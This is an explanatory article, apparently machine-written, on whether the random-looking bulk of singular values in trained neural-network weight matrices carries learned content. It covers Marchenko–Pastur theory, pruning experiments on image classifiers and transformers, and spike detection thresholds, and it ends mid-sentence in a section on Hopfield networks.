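# Does the Random-Looking Part of Trained Weight Matrices Do Anything?

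## What is the bulk of a weight spectrum, and what could it mean for it to have a function?

A neural network is a series of layers, and most of what it has learned is stored in the layers' weight matrices. A weight matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The layer multiplies an incoming list of numbers (the input vector) by this matrix, usually adds a fixed offset, and passes the result on, often through a simple nonlinear function. The matrix entries start as random numbers, and training adjusts them in small steps until the network does its task well. A trained matrix is therefore the sum of its random starting values and the changes made by training, but we can seldom tell the two apart by looking at the entries.

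Researchers look at a weight matrix's singular values, which are non-negative numbers that measure how strongly the matrix acts in different directions. In many trained matrices, most singular values lie in a range that a matrix of random numbers would also produce. These singular values, and the parts of the matrix that correspond to them, are called the bulk. (The word also refers to the crowded part of the spectrum of the loss's second derivatives, which is a different object.) Whether the bulk does anything matters to people who compress networks, because some of their methods discard it. It also matters to people who try to explain a network from its weights, because the answer determines how much of each matrix they have to explain.

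### A weight matrix as a sum of components

The singular value decomposition rewrites any matrix W, with m rows and n columns, as a sum of simple terms:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ

Here k is the smaller of m and n. Each term, called a component, consists of an input direction v and an output direction u, both of length one, and a singular value σ. Components are usually ordered from the largest σ to the smallest. The input directions are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions.

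For an input x, one component contributes σ(v·x)u to the layer's output. The product v·x measures how much of x lies along v, σ scales that amount, and the result sets how far the output moves along u. Researchers say the component "reads" the direction v and "writes" the direction u. The layer's full output is the sum of these contributions. Researchers delete a component by setting its σ to zero, which removes σ(v·x)u from the output and leaves the other contributions unchanged. The size of the change depends on the input as well as on σ.

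The squares of a matrix's singular values add up to the sum of the squares of its entries. This total, called the matrix's energy, gives a rough measure of how large a deletion is.

### The singular values of pure noise

A matrix of random numbers has no preferred direction, yet its singular values are far from equal. Marchenko and Pastur (1967), in *Distribution of eigenvalues for some sets of random matrices*, worked out how they spread. Take a matrix with m rows and n columns, m no larger than n, whose entries are independent with mean zero and standard deviation s. As both dimensions grow in a fixed ratio, the histogram of singular values settles on a fixed curve with two sharp ends:

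lower edge = s√n(1 − √(m/n))
upper edge = s√n(1 + √(m/n))

If a is the lower edge of the curve and b is the upper edge, the height of the curve at a singular value x between them is √((b² − x²)(x² − a²)) / (πms²x). Outside the edges, the height is zero. For a matrix with more rows than columns, the formula applies to the transpose, which has the same singular values.

The curve depends only on the shape of the matrix and on s, so the entries may follow a bell curve or a uniform distribution. In *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2026) state the theorem for any independent, identically distributed entries with mean zero and a finite fourth moment. The last condition excludes only distributions with very frequent extreme values. This generality makes the law useful for networks. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats,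 Thamm and Rosenow (2024) note that the weight matrices of large, freshly initialized networks typically follow it closely.

Suppose s = 0.02. For a 1024 by 4096 matrix, √n is 64 and √(m/n) is one half, so s√n is 1.28 and the edges are 0.64 and 1.92. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, √(m/n) is one, and the edges are 0 and 2.56. The curve for a square matrix is a quarter circle that is highest at zero, a special case of the law that Martin and Mahoney (2018) point out in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*. Noise in a square matrix therefore produces many singular values close to zero, while noise in the 1024 by 4096 matrix produces practically none below 0.64.

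(Readers who go to the literature will meet other scales. Martin and Mahoney, for instance, plot squared singular values divided by the larger dimension, and on that scale the edges of the 1024 by 4096 matrix are 0.0001 and 0.0009.)

Real matrices are finite, so the edges blur a little. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) corrects for this using the Tracy–Widom distribution, which describes how the largest singular value of a random matrix fluctuates. With the paper's settings, the correction moves the upper edge of the 1024 by 4096 example by less than 0.002, which is negligible.

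Choosing s is a bigger problem. The value from initialization no longer applies, because training and weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero) change the scale of the matrix. A few large learned components also inflate the overall variance. Staats and colleagues use the variance of each trained matrix. Nishikawa and colleagues compare two ways of fitting the curve to the histogram and find that they mostly agree on how many singular values exceed the upper edge. The counts differ more where the law fits less well. In one layer of a small image classifier, they were 226 and 260 out of 1,024.

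A poor estimate of the noise level can cause much larger errors. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) infer the noise level from the median squared singular value, using a formula they call approximate. For a square matrix of pure noise, this formula would place the upper edge at about 57 percent of its true position and count about 31 percent of the singular values as outliers. For the square query matrices of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, the paper reports an average of 1,519 outliers per matrix, or 37 percent of the 4,096 singular values, and noise alone would account for most of them.

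### Three regions of the spectrum

The two edges divide the spectrum of a trained matrix into upper outliers (above the upper edge), the bulk (between the edges) and lower outliers (below the lower edge). In the 1024 by 4096 example, a component with singular value 3.1 is an upper outlier, one with 1.2 belongs to the bulk, and one with 0.3 is a lower outlier.

The same singular value of 0.3 belongs to the bulk in the 4096 by 4096 matrix. The bulk of a square matrix has a lower edge of zero, and singular values cannot be negative, so none can fall below it. Staats and colleagues use this to explain why small singular values can carry learned content in non-square matrices. In those matrices, every direction starts with a singular value well above zero, and training can weaken a direction relative to the rest by lowering its singular value. A very small singular value in a non-square matrix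 is therefore evidence that it changed after initialization. Being small and being in the bulk are different properties, although much of the literature treats them as the same.

Upper outliers develop as training proceeds. *From SGD to Spectra* (2025) tracks this in histograms taken after 0, 200 and 400 batches of training data. At 200 batches, the Marchenko–Pastur curve begins to miss singular values near its upper end, and by 400 a lasting shoulder lies outside it.

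How much of a matrix the bulk takes up varies a great deal:

- In one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained on handwritten digits, Nishikawa and colleagues find 11 of 4,096 singular values above the upper edge.
- Berlyand and colleagues show two matrices from the same trained vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The bulk holds 99.73 percent of the spectrum in one and 73 percent in the other.
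- In a middle block of Pythia, an open language model, Staats and colleagues find that the attention-output matrix lies wholly between the edges. The up-projection matrix in a block of BERT, an older language model, has outliers at both ends.

The 73 percent figure comes from a matrix that fits the law poorly (an error of 0.74, against 0.01 for the other one), so the singular values it counts lie between the edges but may not be distributed as noise would be. Many large modern networks also have heavy-tailed spectra, which fall off slowly with no clean gap between bulk and outliers, so the location of their upper edge is partly a convention.

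### What truncation removes

Most experiments on small components use truncation, which deletes components in order from the smallest singular value up to a chosen point. Among all matrices with a given number of components, the truncated one is closest to the original, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. Truncation can also save memory, because storing r components of an m by n matrix takes r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. For a 1024 by 4096 matrix, it saves memory once fewer than 820 of the 1,024 components remain.

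Truncation makes it hard to test the bulk on its own, though, because it removes the lower outliers first. The 1024 by 4096 matrix might, for example, have 40 lower outliers, 950 bulk components and 34 upper outliers. Deleting the smallest 40 components would leave the bulk untouched. Deleting the smallest tenth, 102 components, would remove all 40 lower outliers and only 62 bulk components. If the network then got worse, the lower outliers might account for all of the damage. Deleting more components wouldn't resolve this, because the lower outliers would already be gone. Marchenko–Pastur pruning, which motivates *Asymptotic behavior of eigenvalues of large rank perturbations of large random matrices* (2025), sets every singular value below the upper edge to zero, so in this example it would remove the 40 lower outliers and all 950 bulk components together.

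A truncation result alone therefore doesn't show what the bulk does. To test the bulk of a non-square matrix, an experimenter has to delete components between the two edges and leave the lower outliers in place. In a square matrix, lower outliers can't be confused with the bulk, but a light truncation still tests only the weakest end of the bulk.

The size of the edit also depends on the shape of the matrix. By the Marchenko–Pastur formula, the smallest tenth of the components holds less than 0.1 percent of the energy in a square noise matrix, but about 3 percent in a 1024 by 4096 one. "Removing the bottom 10 percent" may therefore be a much larger edit in one paper than in another.

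### Four things the bulk could be

The bulk is called "random" because a histogram of its singular values looks like the one a matrix of independent random entries would give. Whether it has a function depends on how the network would behave without it. A component can come straight from the random initialization and still be needed, so whether training shaped it and whether removing it changes the network's behavior on real inputs are separate questions. Their answers can combine in four ways, all worth testing.

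- The bulk is inert: it can go, piece by piece or all at once, and the network behaves as before. It is like sawdust left in a finished cabinet.
- The bulk is unlearned but later layers rely on it: training left it alone and fitted the rest of the network around it. A locksmith might cut a key at random and then build the lock to match.
- The bulk is learned and useful, with its content spread over many weak components. Nobody misses one singer from the back rows of a choir, but everybody would notice if the back rows went home.
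- The bulk is learned and harmful: training put something there that makes the network worse at the task in hand. A tennis player can pick up a bad habit in practice and play better once it is gone.

Each of these has some support in the literature. Nishikawa and colleagues write that singular values within the Marchenko–Pastur range "are regarded as noise", in effect treating them as inert for compression. Berlyand and colleagues also build their theory on a random part plus a structured part, but they call this a modelling device and do not claim that every direction below the upper edge is noise. Staats and colleagues provide evidence that a network can rely on unlearned weights. They trained a small image classifier with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values, and deleting much of those layers' spectra reduced its accuracy to chance. The same paper cites Sharma, Ash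 and Misra, who found that removing small components can improve a language model, which would fit with some of them being harmful.

Damage after a deletion could mean either that the network relied on unlearned weights or that the deleted weights held useful learned content. If later layers merely adapted to the bulk, a different random draw at the start of training would have served about as well, but a new draw could not replace content that training wrote into the bulk. A bulk of several thousand components could also contain all four kinds. A single deletion shows only their net effect, so accuracy might stay the same because a loss and a gain cancel.

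Whether the bulk appears to have a function can also depend on the test. Dewage and colleagues deleted a random selection of below-threshold components, roughly a quarter of the total, from the attention matrices of LLaMA-1-7B. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday sentence completion, fell only from 76.1 to 75.4 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across school and professional subjects, it fell from 35.2 to 29.2 percent, where guessing gives 25. Someone who had run only HellaSwag could easily have concluded that the deleted components did nothing. Outliers below the bulk cannot explain the loss because these matrices are square, and a threshold that is too low only reduces the number of components eligible for deletion. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because they did not repeat the experiment with other random selections.

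## What happened when the bulk was removed from image classifiers?

Much of the case for treating the bulk as leftover noise comes from experiments on image classifiers between 2022 and 2025. Researchers checked which components of a trained matrix looked random, deleted many of them, and measured how many images the network still classified correctly.

### Three comparisons with random matrices

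Thamm, Staats and Rosenow compared trained classifiers with random matrices in three ways in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022). They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Some had three fully connected hidden layers, and one was miniAlexNet, a small convolutional network, which slides filters across the image. They also downloaded AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19, larger networks already trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 networks classified every training image correctly. On new images, the fully connected ones were about 55 percent accurate and miniAlexNet was 78.5 percent accurate.

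Training changed the overall spectrum little. Most singular values still fitted a Marchenko–Pastur curve with parameters close to those at initialization, while some larger ones were above its upper edge. This fit is a loose test, because the researchers adjusted the curve's upper edge and noise level for each trained matrix.

The gaps between neighbouring singular values give a finer test. The singular values of a random matrix repel one another, so two of them seldom lie very close together. Thamm and colleagues rescaled each spectrum so that the average gap was one everywhere. For a random matrix, a gap of size g then has probability density (πg/2)exp(−πg²/4), known as the Wigner surmise. It implies that only 0.8 percent of gaps are smaller than a tenth of the average, compared with 9.5 percent for values scattered independently. (*Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026) describes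 a shortcut, which is to divide the smaller of two neighbouring gaps by the larger. The ratio averages about 0.531 for a random matrix and 0.386 for independent values.) The gaps in the trained matrices followed the surmise closely. Thamm and colleagues' test at the 5 percent level rejected it for AlexNet's first fully connected layer, but there were no more rejections overall than expected by chance.

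Thamm and colleagues also compared the directions of the components with those of a random matrix. In a random matrix whose input directions have m entries each, the entries follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√m, which they call the Porter–Thomas distribution. With 512 entries, the standard deviation is about 0.044. A direction shaped by training might have a few very large entries, or entries mostly on one side of zero. To detect such differences, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the actual entries and that of the bell curve. The test converts this gap into a p-value, the probability that a random vector would deviate at least as much. In most of the networks, directions with small and intermediate singular values passed the test, while those with the largest failed.

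In a follow-up, *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022) found that 14.3 percent of the 1,024 components in the first hidden layer of a fully connected network deviated from the random pattern. The other 86 percent or so passed the test for randomness. The deviations began at a singular value of 2.3, so this test, which looks at directions, put the boundary close to the Marchenko–Pastur edge of about 2 found by fitting the singular values.

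MiniAlexNet was an exception, because the directions with the smallest singular values in its second convolutional layer also failed the Porter–Thomas test. Thamm and colleagues caution that this matrix has only 300 components, which makes the statistics less reliable. But the matrix is also far from square (300 by 3,750 after they rearranged the filters into a table), so it could have lower outliers, and small, non-random directions would naturally appear among them.

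### Deleting components from the trained networks

Staats and colleagues also measured accuracy while truncating the matrices. In miniAlexNet's second convolutional layer, they could delete about 90 percent of the components before accuracy on the training images dropped sharply. Accuracy on new images also depended only on the largest components, and they found the same in one dense layer each of AlexNet and VGG19. They concluded that small singular values and their directions "do not encode information".

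The deletions show only that an oversized classifier can lose most of the bulk in one layer and still do its one task about as well. All these networks had spare capacity, and the CIFAR-10 networks could memorize the entire training set even when its labels were random. The curves also come from truncating one layer while leaving the others whole, and they measure only accuracy on the task the network was trained for. Accuracy changes only when the network's top-ranked class changes, so a deletion could slightly alter every output without changing accuracy.

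The miniAlexNet result also shows that non-random components aren't always needed. The smallest components in that convolutional layer had failed the randomness test, yet the network could do without them.

### Filtering networks trained on wrong labels

Staats and colleagues found the opposite mismatch when they shuffled some of the training labels. A network trained on these labels has to learn the general rule and also memorize the images whose labels break it. Every network still reached 100 percent accuracy on its training set, including the wrong labels. Accuracy on new images fell from 57.0 percent with clean labels to 48.3 percent with 20 percent of the labels shuffled, 40.6 percent with 40 percent shuffled, and 23.1 percent with 80 percent shuffled.

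The memorized exceptions lay mainly in components of intermediate size. When miniAlexNet had learned entirely random labels, its training accuracy dropped sharply once more than 30 percent of the components in the second convolutional layer were removed. With clean labels, the threshold was about 90 percent. A plausible reason is that thousands of images support the general rule and push the weights in the same few directions, while only one image supports each exception. In the fully connected network, the intermediate directions still looked random by the Porter–Thomas test, even though the network could not reproduce what it had memorized without them.

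Deleting the components that store wrong labels can therefore improve a classifier. Those labels don't help with new images, so removing the components does little harm and may stop them from interfering. With 40 percent of labels shuffled, deleting about 90 percent of the singular values in the hidden layers raised test accuracy by up to 2.5 percent.

The full filter also shrinks the large singular values. When a learned component is added to noise, its singular value comes out larger than it would be alone, because the noise pushes it away from the bulk. Random matrix theory gives the size of this push, so it can be undone. For an m by n matrix with m no larger than n and noise of standard deviation s, let q = m/n and let σ be the observed singular value. The corrected value σ₀ is

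a = (σ/(s√n))² − q − 1
σ₀ = s√n · √((a + √(a² − 4q))/2)

In the earlier 1024 by 4096 example, where s is 0.02 and the upper edge is 1.92, a singular value of 10 shrinks to 9.90, one of 3.1 to 2.73, and one of 1.95 to 1.09. The correction is therefore small for the strongest components and large for those just outside the bulk. (The filtering paper prints the formula without the division by two, which would make the largest singular values larger still. Nishikawa and colleagues give the version used here.)

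Deleting and shrinking together raised test accuracy by about 1 percent on average with 20 percent of labels shuffled, and by up to 6 percent at higher noise levels. Shuffling 40 percent of the labels had lowered accuracy by 16 points, and the two steps recovered only a small part of that loss.

The gain also depended on how long the network had been trained. Staats and colleagues trained a second set of networks for 500 passes through the data instead of 100, far beyond the point where they had memorized all of it. Filtering these networks brought no improvement, and accuracy began to fall after fewer deletions. The researchers think the rule and the exceptions had mixed across the spectrum, so no cutoff could separate them cleanly. Filtering also didn't improve the pretrained VGG19's accuracy on test images. The best setting gained 0.3 percent on the images used to choose it, but the gain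 disappeared on others.

In all of these filtering runs, the researchers chose how much to delete by trying successive cuts in each layer and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on 2,000 held-out images. They used the Marchenko–Pastur edge only to determine which large singular values to shrink. So the gains show that a useful cut existed, but not that the researchers could have found it using the Marchenko–Pastur law.

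### Pruning at the edge during training

Berlyand, Sandier and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Accuracy in Deep Learning Using Random Matrix Theory*, used the Marchenko–Pastur law to choose the cutoff without using held-out images. They fitted the law's curve to each layer with bulk eigenvalue matching analysis, which estimates the noise level by matching the observed eigenvalues to those that noise would produce. They set the cutoff at the curve's upper edge plus a small Tracy–Widom margin. If the fit was good enough, they deleted a portion of the components below the cutoff.

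They did this every seven epochs (passes through the training data) and continued training after each cut. In the runs on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they planned to delete 23 percent of the below-edge components at epoch 7, 47 percent at epoch 14 and all of them by epoch 35. They stored the truncated matrix as two thinner ones where that saved memory. The networks ended with 43 to 49 percent fewer parameters.

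Accuracy on MNIST was between 70 and 85 percent without pruning and about 98.5 percent with it. On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing instead of digits, it was between 65 and 70 percent without pruning and about 89 percent with it. But the unpruned networks were weak baselines. Fully connected networks commonly reach about 98 percent on MNIST without pruning, and these did poorly even on their training images, so their training had evidently stalled. When Berlyand and colleagues gave an unpruned Fashion-MNIST network as much computing time as its pruned counterpart, most of the gap closed, with the unpruned network reaching about 84 percent and the pruned one about 89.7.

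Their plots also show accuracy staying nearly level at each cut and rising during the training that followed, so the improvement came from easier training after the cuts. Because the remaining weights could adjust after every cut, we can't use the final accuracy to judge what the deleted components would have contributed to a finished network. Berlyand and colleagues also warn that removing all the small singular values may make the network underfit, and they report that keeping some of them helped.

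The group supports the method with a proof in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues, 2025). They model a trained matrix as W = R + S, where R is independent noise and S has a fixed number of strong components. They prove that, for large enough matrices and under limits on the size of the neighbouring layers, deleting R barely changes the network's accuracy. Deleting R also lowers the training loss, because the loss includes a penalty proportional to the energy of the weights and R no longer adds to it. Intuitively, the noise scatters its output over many directions, and the later layers average it away.

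The theorem assumes that R is independent of later layers and that the number of strong components stays fixed as the matrix grows. If training has fitted later layers to R, the first assumption is false and the averaging argument fails. *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers* (2025) studies signals that violate the second assumption because their number of components grows in proportion to the matrix. These signals reshape the bulk itself. The theorem therefore shows that the bulk is removable if it is independent noise, but whether it is independent noise is in dispute.

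### A different noise model moves the edge

The Marchenko–Pastur law assumes that all the noise has the same variance. Wu, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Weight matrices compression based on PDB model in deep neural networks*, replace this assumption with a "population double bulk" model, in which the noise has two variance levels. They estimate both levels and the proportion of noise at each from the spectrum, then use these estimates to place the boundary.

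A second noise level can shift the boundary considerably. If half the rows of the 1024 by 4096 matrix have noise with standard deviation 0.0141 and the other half 0.0245, the overall standard deviation is still 0.02 and the standard formula still puts the upper edge at 1.92, but the true edge of this noise is about 2.15. A component with singular value 2.0 would then be an upper outlier under the standard law but part of the bulk under the double-bulk model. *Data Field Theory* (2026) makes the same point about separating signal from noise in general.

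Wu and colleagues tested their model on networks including VGG16, ResNet18 (another convolutional classifier) and a large vision transformer. They report that it fits the observed spectra better than the single-variance law and gives matrices with fewer components at the same test accuracy. This suggests that some components above the ordinary edge can also be removed. Those components are not necessarily noise, because a network can learn components that a particular test doesn't need.

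Nishikawa and colleagues found that the position of the cut can matter very little. In one layer of LeNet, a small convolutional classifier, their two ways of fitting the same law kept 138 and 117 of 500 components. After truncation of every layer, both versions of the network scored 76.3 percent on CIFAR-10. Keeping or removing the components near the cut evidently made little difference to that network's accuracy. This is convenient for compression but doesn't help determine which of those components are noise.

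### Vision transformers

In a 2025 paper, Berlyand and colleagues moved from small networks to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. Their pruning method still fits the Marchenko–Pastur law to each matrix, but uses the fit only to decide how much to prune. It removes small individual entries from the weight matrices and the singular vectors, and leaves the singular values alone.

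The procedure runs for 19 cycles on an already trained network. In cycle t, the target share of a matrix's remaining entries to remove is

6% × [(1 − fit error) × (share of singular values below the upper edge)]^(1.5/t)

For the two ViT-B/16 matrices described earlier, this gives 5.9 percent in the first cycle for the one that closely resembles noise and 0.5 percent for the one that fits the noise law poorly. By the last cycle the figures are 6.0 and 5.3 percent, so the fit to the noise law barely affects the percentage. Between cycles, the method shrinks all the weights slightly without using any data. It retrains the network on images only at the end, with the removed entries held at zero.

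| Model | Accuracy before pruning | Entries removed | Accuracy lost before retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | about 30% | 1.1 points | 84.5% (1 epoch) |
| ViT-L/16 | 85.85% | 30% | 0.8 points | 85.85% (1 epoch) |
| ViT-L/16 | 85.85% | 50% | not given | 84.48% (12 epochs) |

Zeroing small entries slightly changes every component of a matrix and can leave the bulk largely in place, so these compression results, though good, are not evidence that the bulk does nothing.

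Berlyand and colleagues had also tried deleting the small singular values themselves, as their theory recommends, but dropped this approach after it "significantly degraded the network's performance". They give no figures, but the result counts against extending the CIFAR-10 findings to larger image classifiers. It doesn't settle whether removing the bulk caused the damage. The feed-forward matrices in ViT-B/16 are 768 by 3,072, so deleting the smallest singular values would also have removed any outliers below the bulk. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow later found that very small singular values can matter a great deal in language transformers.

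## Can a spectrum look random while the matrix holds learned content?

The damage in ViT-B/16 is hard to reconcile with the view that a random-looking bulk is noise. That view depends on the inference that part of a matrix contains nothing learned if its singular values match those of a random matrix.

### The spectrum leaves out the directions

A 4096 by 4096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries but only 4,096 singular values. The rest of the information is in the input and output directions, which the spectrum does not include. If we rotate all the output directions of a trained matrix W together, and all its input directions together, W becomes AWB, where A and B are rotation matrices. Rotations preserve lengths, so every singular value stays the same.

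The layer now computes something else, though. Suppose one component had a singular value of 10 and read a direction v that the previous layer used. After a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the component reads a direction whose overlap with v is typically about 1/64. An input of length one along v used to produce an output of 10 from this component, and now produces about 0.16. The network has lost what the layer learned, yet the histogram, the gaps between singular values and the number of outliers are all unchanged. (The Porter–Thomas test does look at directions, but the components that held memorized wrong labels passed it.)

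Small changes to a matrix barely affect the spectrum for a related reason. If training changes W by a small amount ΔW, the singular value σᵢ changes, to a first approximation, by uᵢᵀΔWvᵢ. An n by n matrix has only n singular values, while ΔW has n² entries. If ΔW has no special relation to W's singular vectors, only about 1/n of its energy goes into changing the singular values, or 0.02 percent at width 4,096, and most of the rest rotates the singular vectors.

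Researchers have seen this pattern in language models trained further on new data. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports that the singular values stay nearly fixed while the directions rotate by large angles. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) approximates the changes as coordinated rotations of the input and output directions. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) compared LLaMA3-8B before and after training on commonsense questions and found that the spectra largely overlapped, although the top singular values had consistently grown.

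These rotations are weak evidence of hidden learning, because some rotations don't affect what the network computes. If one layer's outputs rotate and the next layer's inputs rotate to match, with no nonlinear function in between, the two layers together compute the same thing as before. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* offers this as the reason the directions rotate so much.

### Learning without a visible change in the spectrum

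A small experiment in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (Wang, Engel and colleagues, 2022) gives better evidence. It trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,500 units on 2,000 synthetic examples, each with 1,000 input values. The network had to learn a function that depended mainly on one hidden direction of the input. Every run started from the same random weights, and only the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights) and the learning rate (the size of its steps) varied.

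| Training method | Spectrum after training | Variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the full data set | Same bulk as at the start | 0.64 |
| Stochastic gradient descent, small steps | Same bulk as at the start | 0.61 |
| Stochastic gradient descent, large steps | Bulk plus one outlier | 0.76 |
| Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight | Heavy tail | 0.79 |

The first network learned to explain 64 percent of the variance while its spectrum stayed as it was at random initialization. Both of its layers were trained, so the output layer may account for part of this fit. Wang and colleagues also prove that when only the first layer is trained, gradient descent drives the training error towards zero while the limiting spectrum stays the same as at initialization, provided the hidden layer is wide enough relative to the input and the steps are not too large.

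A spectrum can look random while the matrix holds learned content because many tiny changes can alter the output substantially when they all push it the same way. In the theorem, the typical change in a singular value stays below a fixed constant, while the singular values grow with the square root of the network's width. The histogram of singular values therefore barely changes in a wide network.

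The theorem concerns the histogram as a whole and doesn't rule out a few outliers. The networks that learned best in the experiment also had visibly different spectra. These results therefore show that a network can learn something without altering the bulk, but not that the most useful learning is usually invisible in the spectrum.

Wang and colleagues then raised the learning rate in steps and trained each network until it fitted the training data almost perfectly. An outlier appeared only above a certain learning rate, and its direction aligned with the hidden direction in the task. Below that rate, the largest singular value stayed at the edge of the bulk and the alignment was weak.

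### The detection threshold

Random matrix theory predicts a threshold of this kind. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché described it in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. Sample covariance matrices summarize how measured quantities vary together. In *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011) proved a version for a noise matrix plus a few added components.

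Take a square noise matrix X with n rows and columns, whose entries have standard deviation 1/√n. Its upper edge is 2. Now add one learned component of strength t, with input direction v and output direction u, so that W = X + tuvᵀ. As n grows, there are two possible outcomes:

- If t is greater than 1, the largest singular value of W settles at t + 1/t. The squared overlap between its direction and the true learned direction is 1 − 1/t².
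- If t is 1 or less, the largest singular value stays at 2, and the overlap of its direction with the learned one goes to zero.

The expression t + 1/t has its minimum, 2, at t = 1, so the outlier emerges smoothly from the edge as t rises above 1. A component with t = 1.5 produces an outlier at 2.17, whose direction has a squared overlap of 0.56 with the learned direction. This means that only slightly more than half of the outlier direction's squared length is learned, and the rest is noise.

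Even when a learned component produces a visible outlier, part of it remains in the bulk. For an input along v, the full matrix produces an output of about t along u. The outlier contributes (t + 1/t)(1 − 1/t²) = t − 1/t³ of this output, and the bulk contributes the remaining 1/t³. For t = 1.5, the bulk's share is 0.30 out of 1.5, or about a fifth. For t = 1.1, it is about two thirds. Keeping the outlier and deleting the bulk would remove that share of the learned response.

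With t = 0.9 there is no outlier, and the histogram has the same limiting shape as for noise alone. The learned component is still in the matrix, but it is spread thinly over the whole bulk, so no single component of W resembles it. Together, the components of W still give an output of about 0.9 along u when the input lies along v.

Rectangular matrices have a different threshold, which is s(mn)^(1/4) in the notation used for the edges. For s = 0.02, a learned component must have a strength above 1.28 to produce an outlier in a 4096 by 4096 matrix. In a 1024 by 4096 matrix the threshold is only 0.91, less than half of that matrix's upper edge of 1.92.

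The formulas describe very large matrices, but they can be accurate at modest sizes. Nishikawa and colleagues added components of strength 3 and 2 to noise matrices ranging from 100 by 200 to 500 by 1,000. The measured squared overlaps matched the predictions to within 0.001. Both components were far above the threshold, though, and the formulas should be less accurate close to it.

### What a later layer receives

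A component without an outlier can still send a clear signal. Suppose the matrix has width 4,096, t is 0.9, and the next layer reads the output along u. For an input x of length one, it receives

uᵀWx = 0.9(v·x) + uᵀXx

The first term is the learned signal. The second is noise, with a typical size of 1/√4096 = 1/64, whatever direction the input has.

If the input lies entirely along v, the signal is 0.9, about 58 times the noise. If one percent of the input's energy lies along v, v·x is 0.1 and the signal is almost 6 times the noise. If the energy is spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, v·x is 1/64 and the signal is 0.9 times the noise.

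The noise's total output has a length of about 1, slightly more than the learned output of 0.9. But it is scattered over 4,096 directions, so a layer that reads only u picks up a small part of it. The largest singular value is the strongest response across all possible pairs of input and output directions. With so many pairs, noise alone can produce a response of 2, which is enough to hide a learned response of 0.9, even though there is far less noise in the particular pair a network uses.

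The theorem doesn't show that trained networks use such components, so that has to be tested empirically. Earlier layers would have to produce inputs along v, and later layers would have to respond to outputs along u. This could easily happen, since training adjusts all the layers together. The theorem also assumes that the learned directions are independent of the noise. That assumption may fail in a real network because training computes each update using the current weights, including the random ones.

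### Many weak components make the bulk wider

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi assume that the number of learned components stays fixed as the matrix grows. *Mesoscopic Rectangular Spikes under Subspace Local Laws* (2026) explains that their argument doesn't directly carry over when the number also grows, because the proof then has to control a growing set of directions at once. *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers* gives equations for the case in which learned components make up a fixed share of the total.

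According to these equations, many learned components are harder to detect than one. A single learned component separates from the bulk when t exceeds 1. If 41 of the 4,096 components of a square matrix are learned and equally strong, they form a separate group only when t exceeds about 1.26. When the learned share is small, the squared threshold rises by an amount proportional to the cube root of that share, so even a small share raises the threshold noticeably.

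Learned components that remain hidden also widen the bulk. If a fifth of the components (819 of 4,096) are learned, each with a strength of 0.9, the paper's equation gives an upper edge of about 2.21 instead of 2. Someone who knew the true noise level would notice the difference.

In a trained matrix, however, researchers have to estimate the noise level from the matrix itself. The learned components in this example add 16 percent to the matrix's energy. If a researcher attributes all the energy to noise, the estimated upper edge rises to 2.16, and only about 17 singular values lie above it. A sensitive test would still reject the hypothesis that the matrix is pure noise, but a researcher who counted the outliers would infer about 17 learned components instead of the actual 819.

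Learned content is even harder to detect in the spectrum if its entries look independent and random. Adding two independent matrices with normally distributed entries gives another such matrix, whose variance is the sum of the two variances. Its spectrum fits the Marchenko–Pastur law perfectly, with a larger s. Learned components with very unequal strengths are easier to detect. *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers* considers squared strengths that follow a power law, in which case the upper part of the combined spectrum follows one too.

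### A memory with a Marchenko–Pastur spectrum

The Hopfield network, a model of memory from the 1980s, shows that a matrix can have a random-looking spectrum even when everything in it is stored information. It has N units, each with the value +1 or −1. To store P patterns, we set the weight between units i and j to

Jᵢⱼ = (1/N)(ξᵢ¹ξⱼ¹ + ξᵢ²ξⱼ² + … + ξᵢᴾξⱼᴾ)

where ξᵢ¹ is the value of unit i in the first pattern, and so on. *Sparse Representations, Inference and Learning* (2023) calls this the Hebb rule and describes how it makes the patterns stable states of the network. Each unit repeatedly takes the sign of its weighted input. If the network starts from a damaged copy of a stored pattern, it can settle back close to the original.

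Suppose a network of N = 4,096 units stores P = 410 patterns and is in the state of the first one. Each unit receives an input of 1 towards its correct value, plus interference from the other 409 patterns, typically about √(P/N), or 0.32. A unit flips only if the interference exceeds 1 in the wrong direction. This happens to about one unit in 1,300, so only about three of the 4,096 are unstable at first. The interference grows as the network stores more patterns, and *A spectral approach to Hebbian-like neural networks* (Agliari, Fachechi and Luongo, 2024) gives the storage limit for random patterns as about 0.14N.

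They also derive the spectrum of J. When the patterns are random, a share 1 − P/N of the eigenvalues is zero, and the rest follow a Marchenko–Pastur distribution with edges

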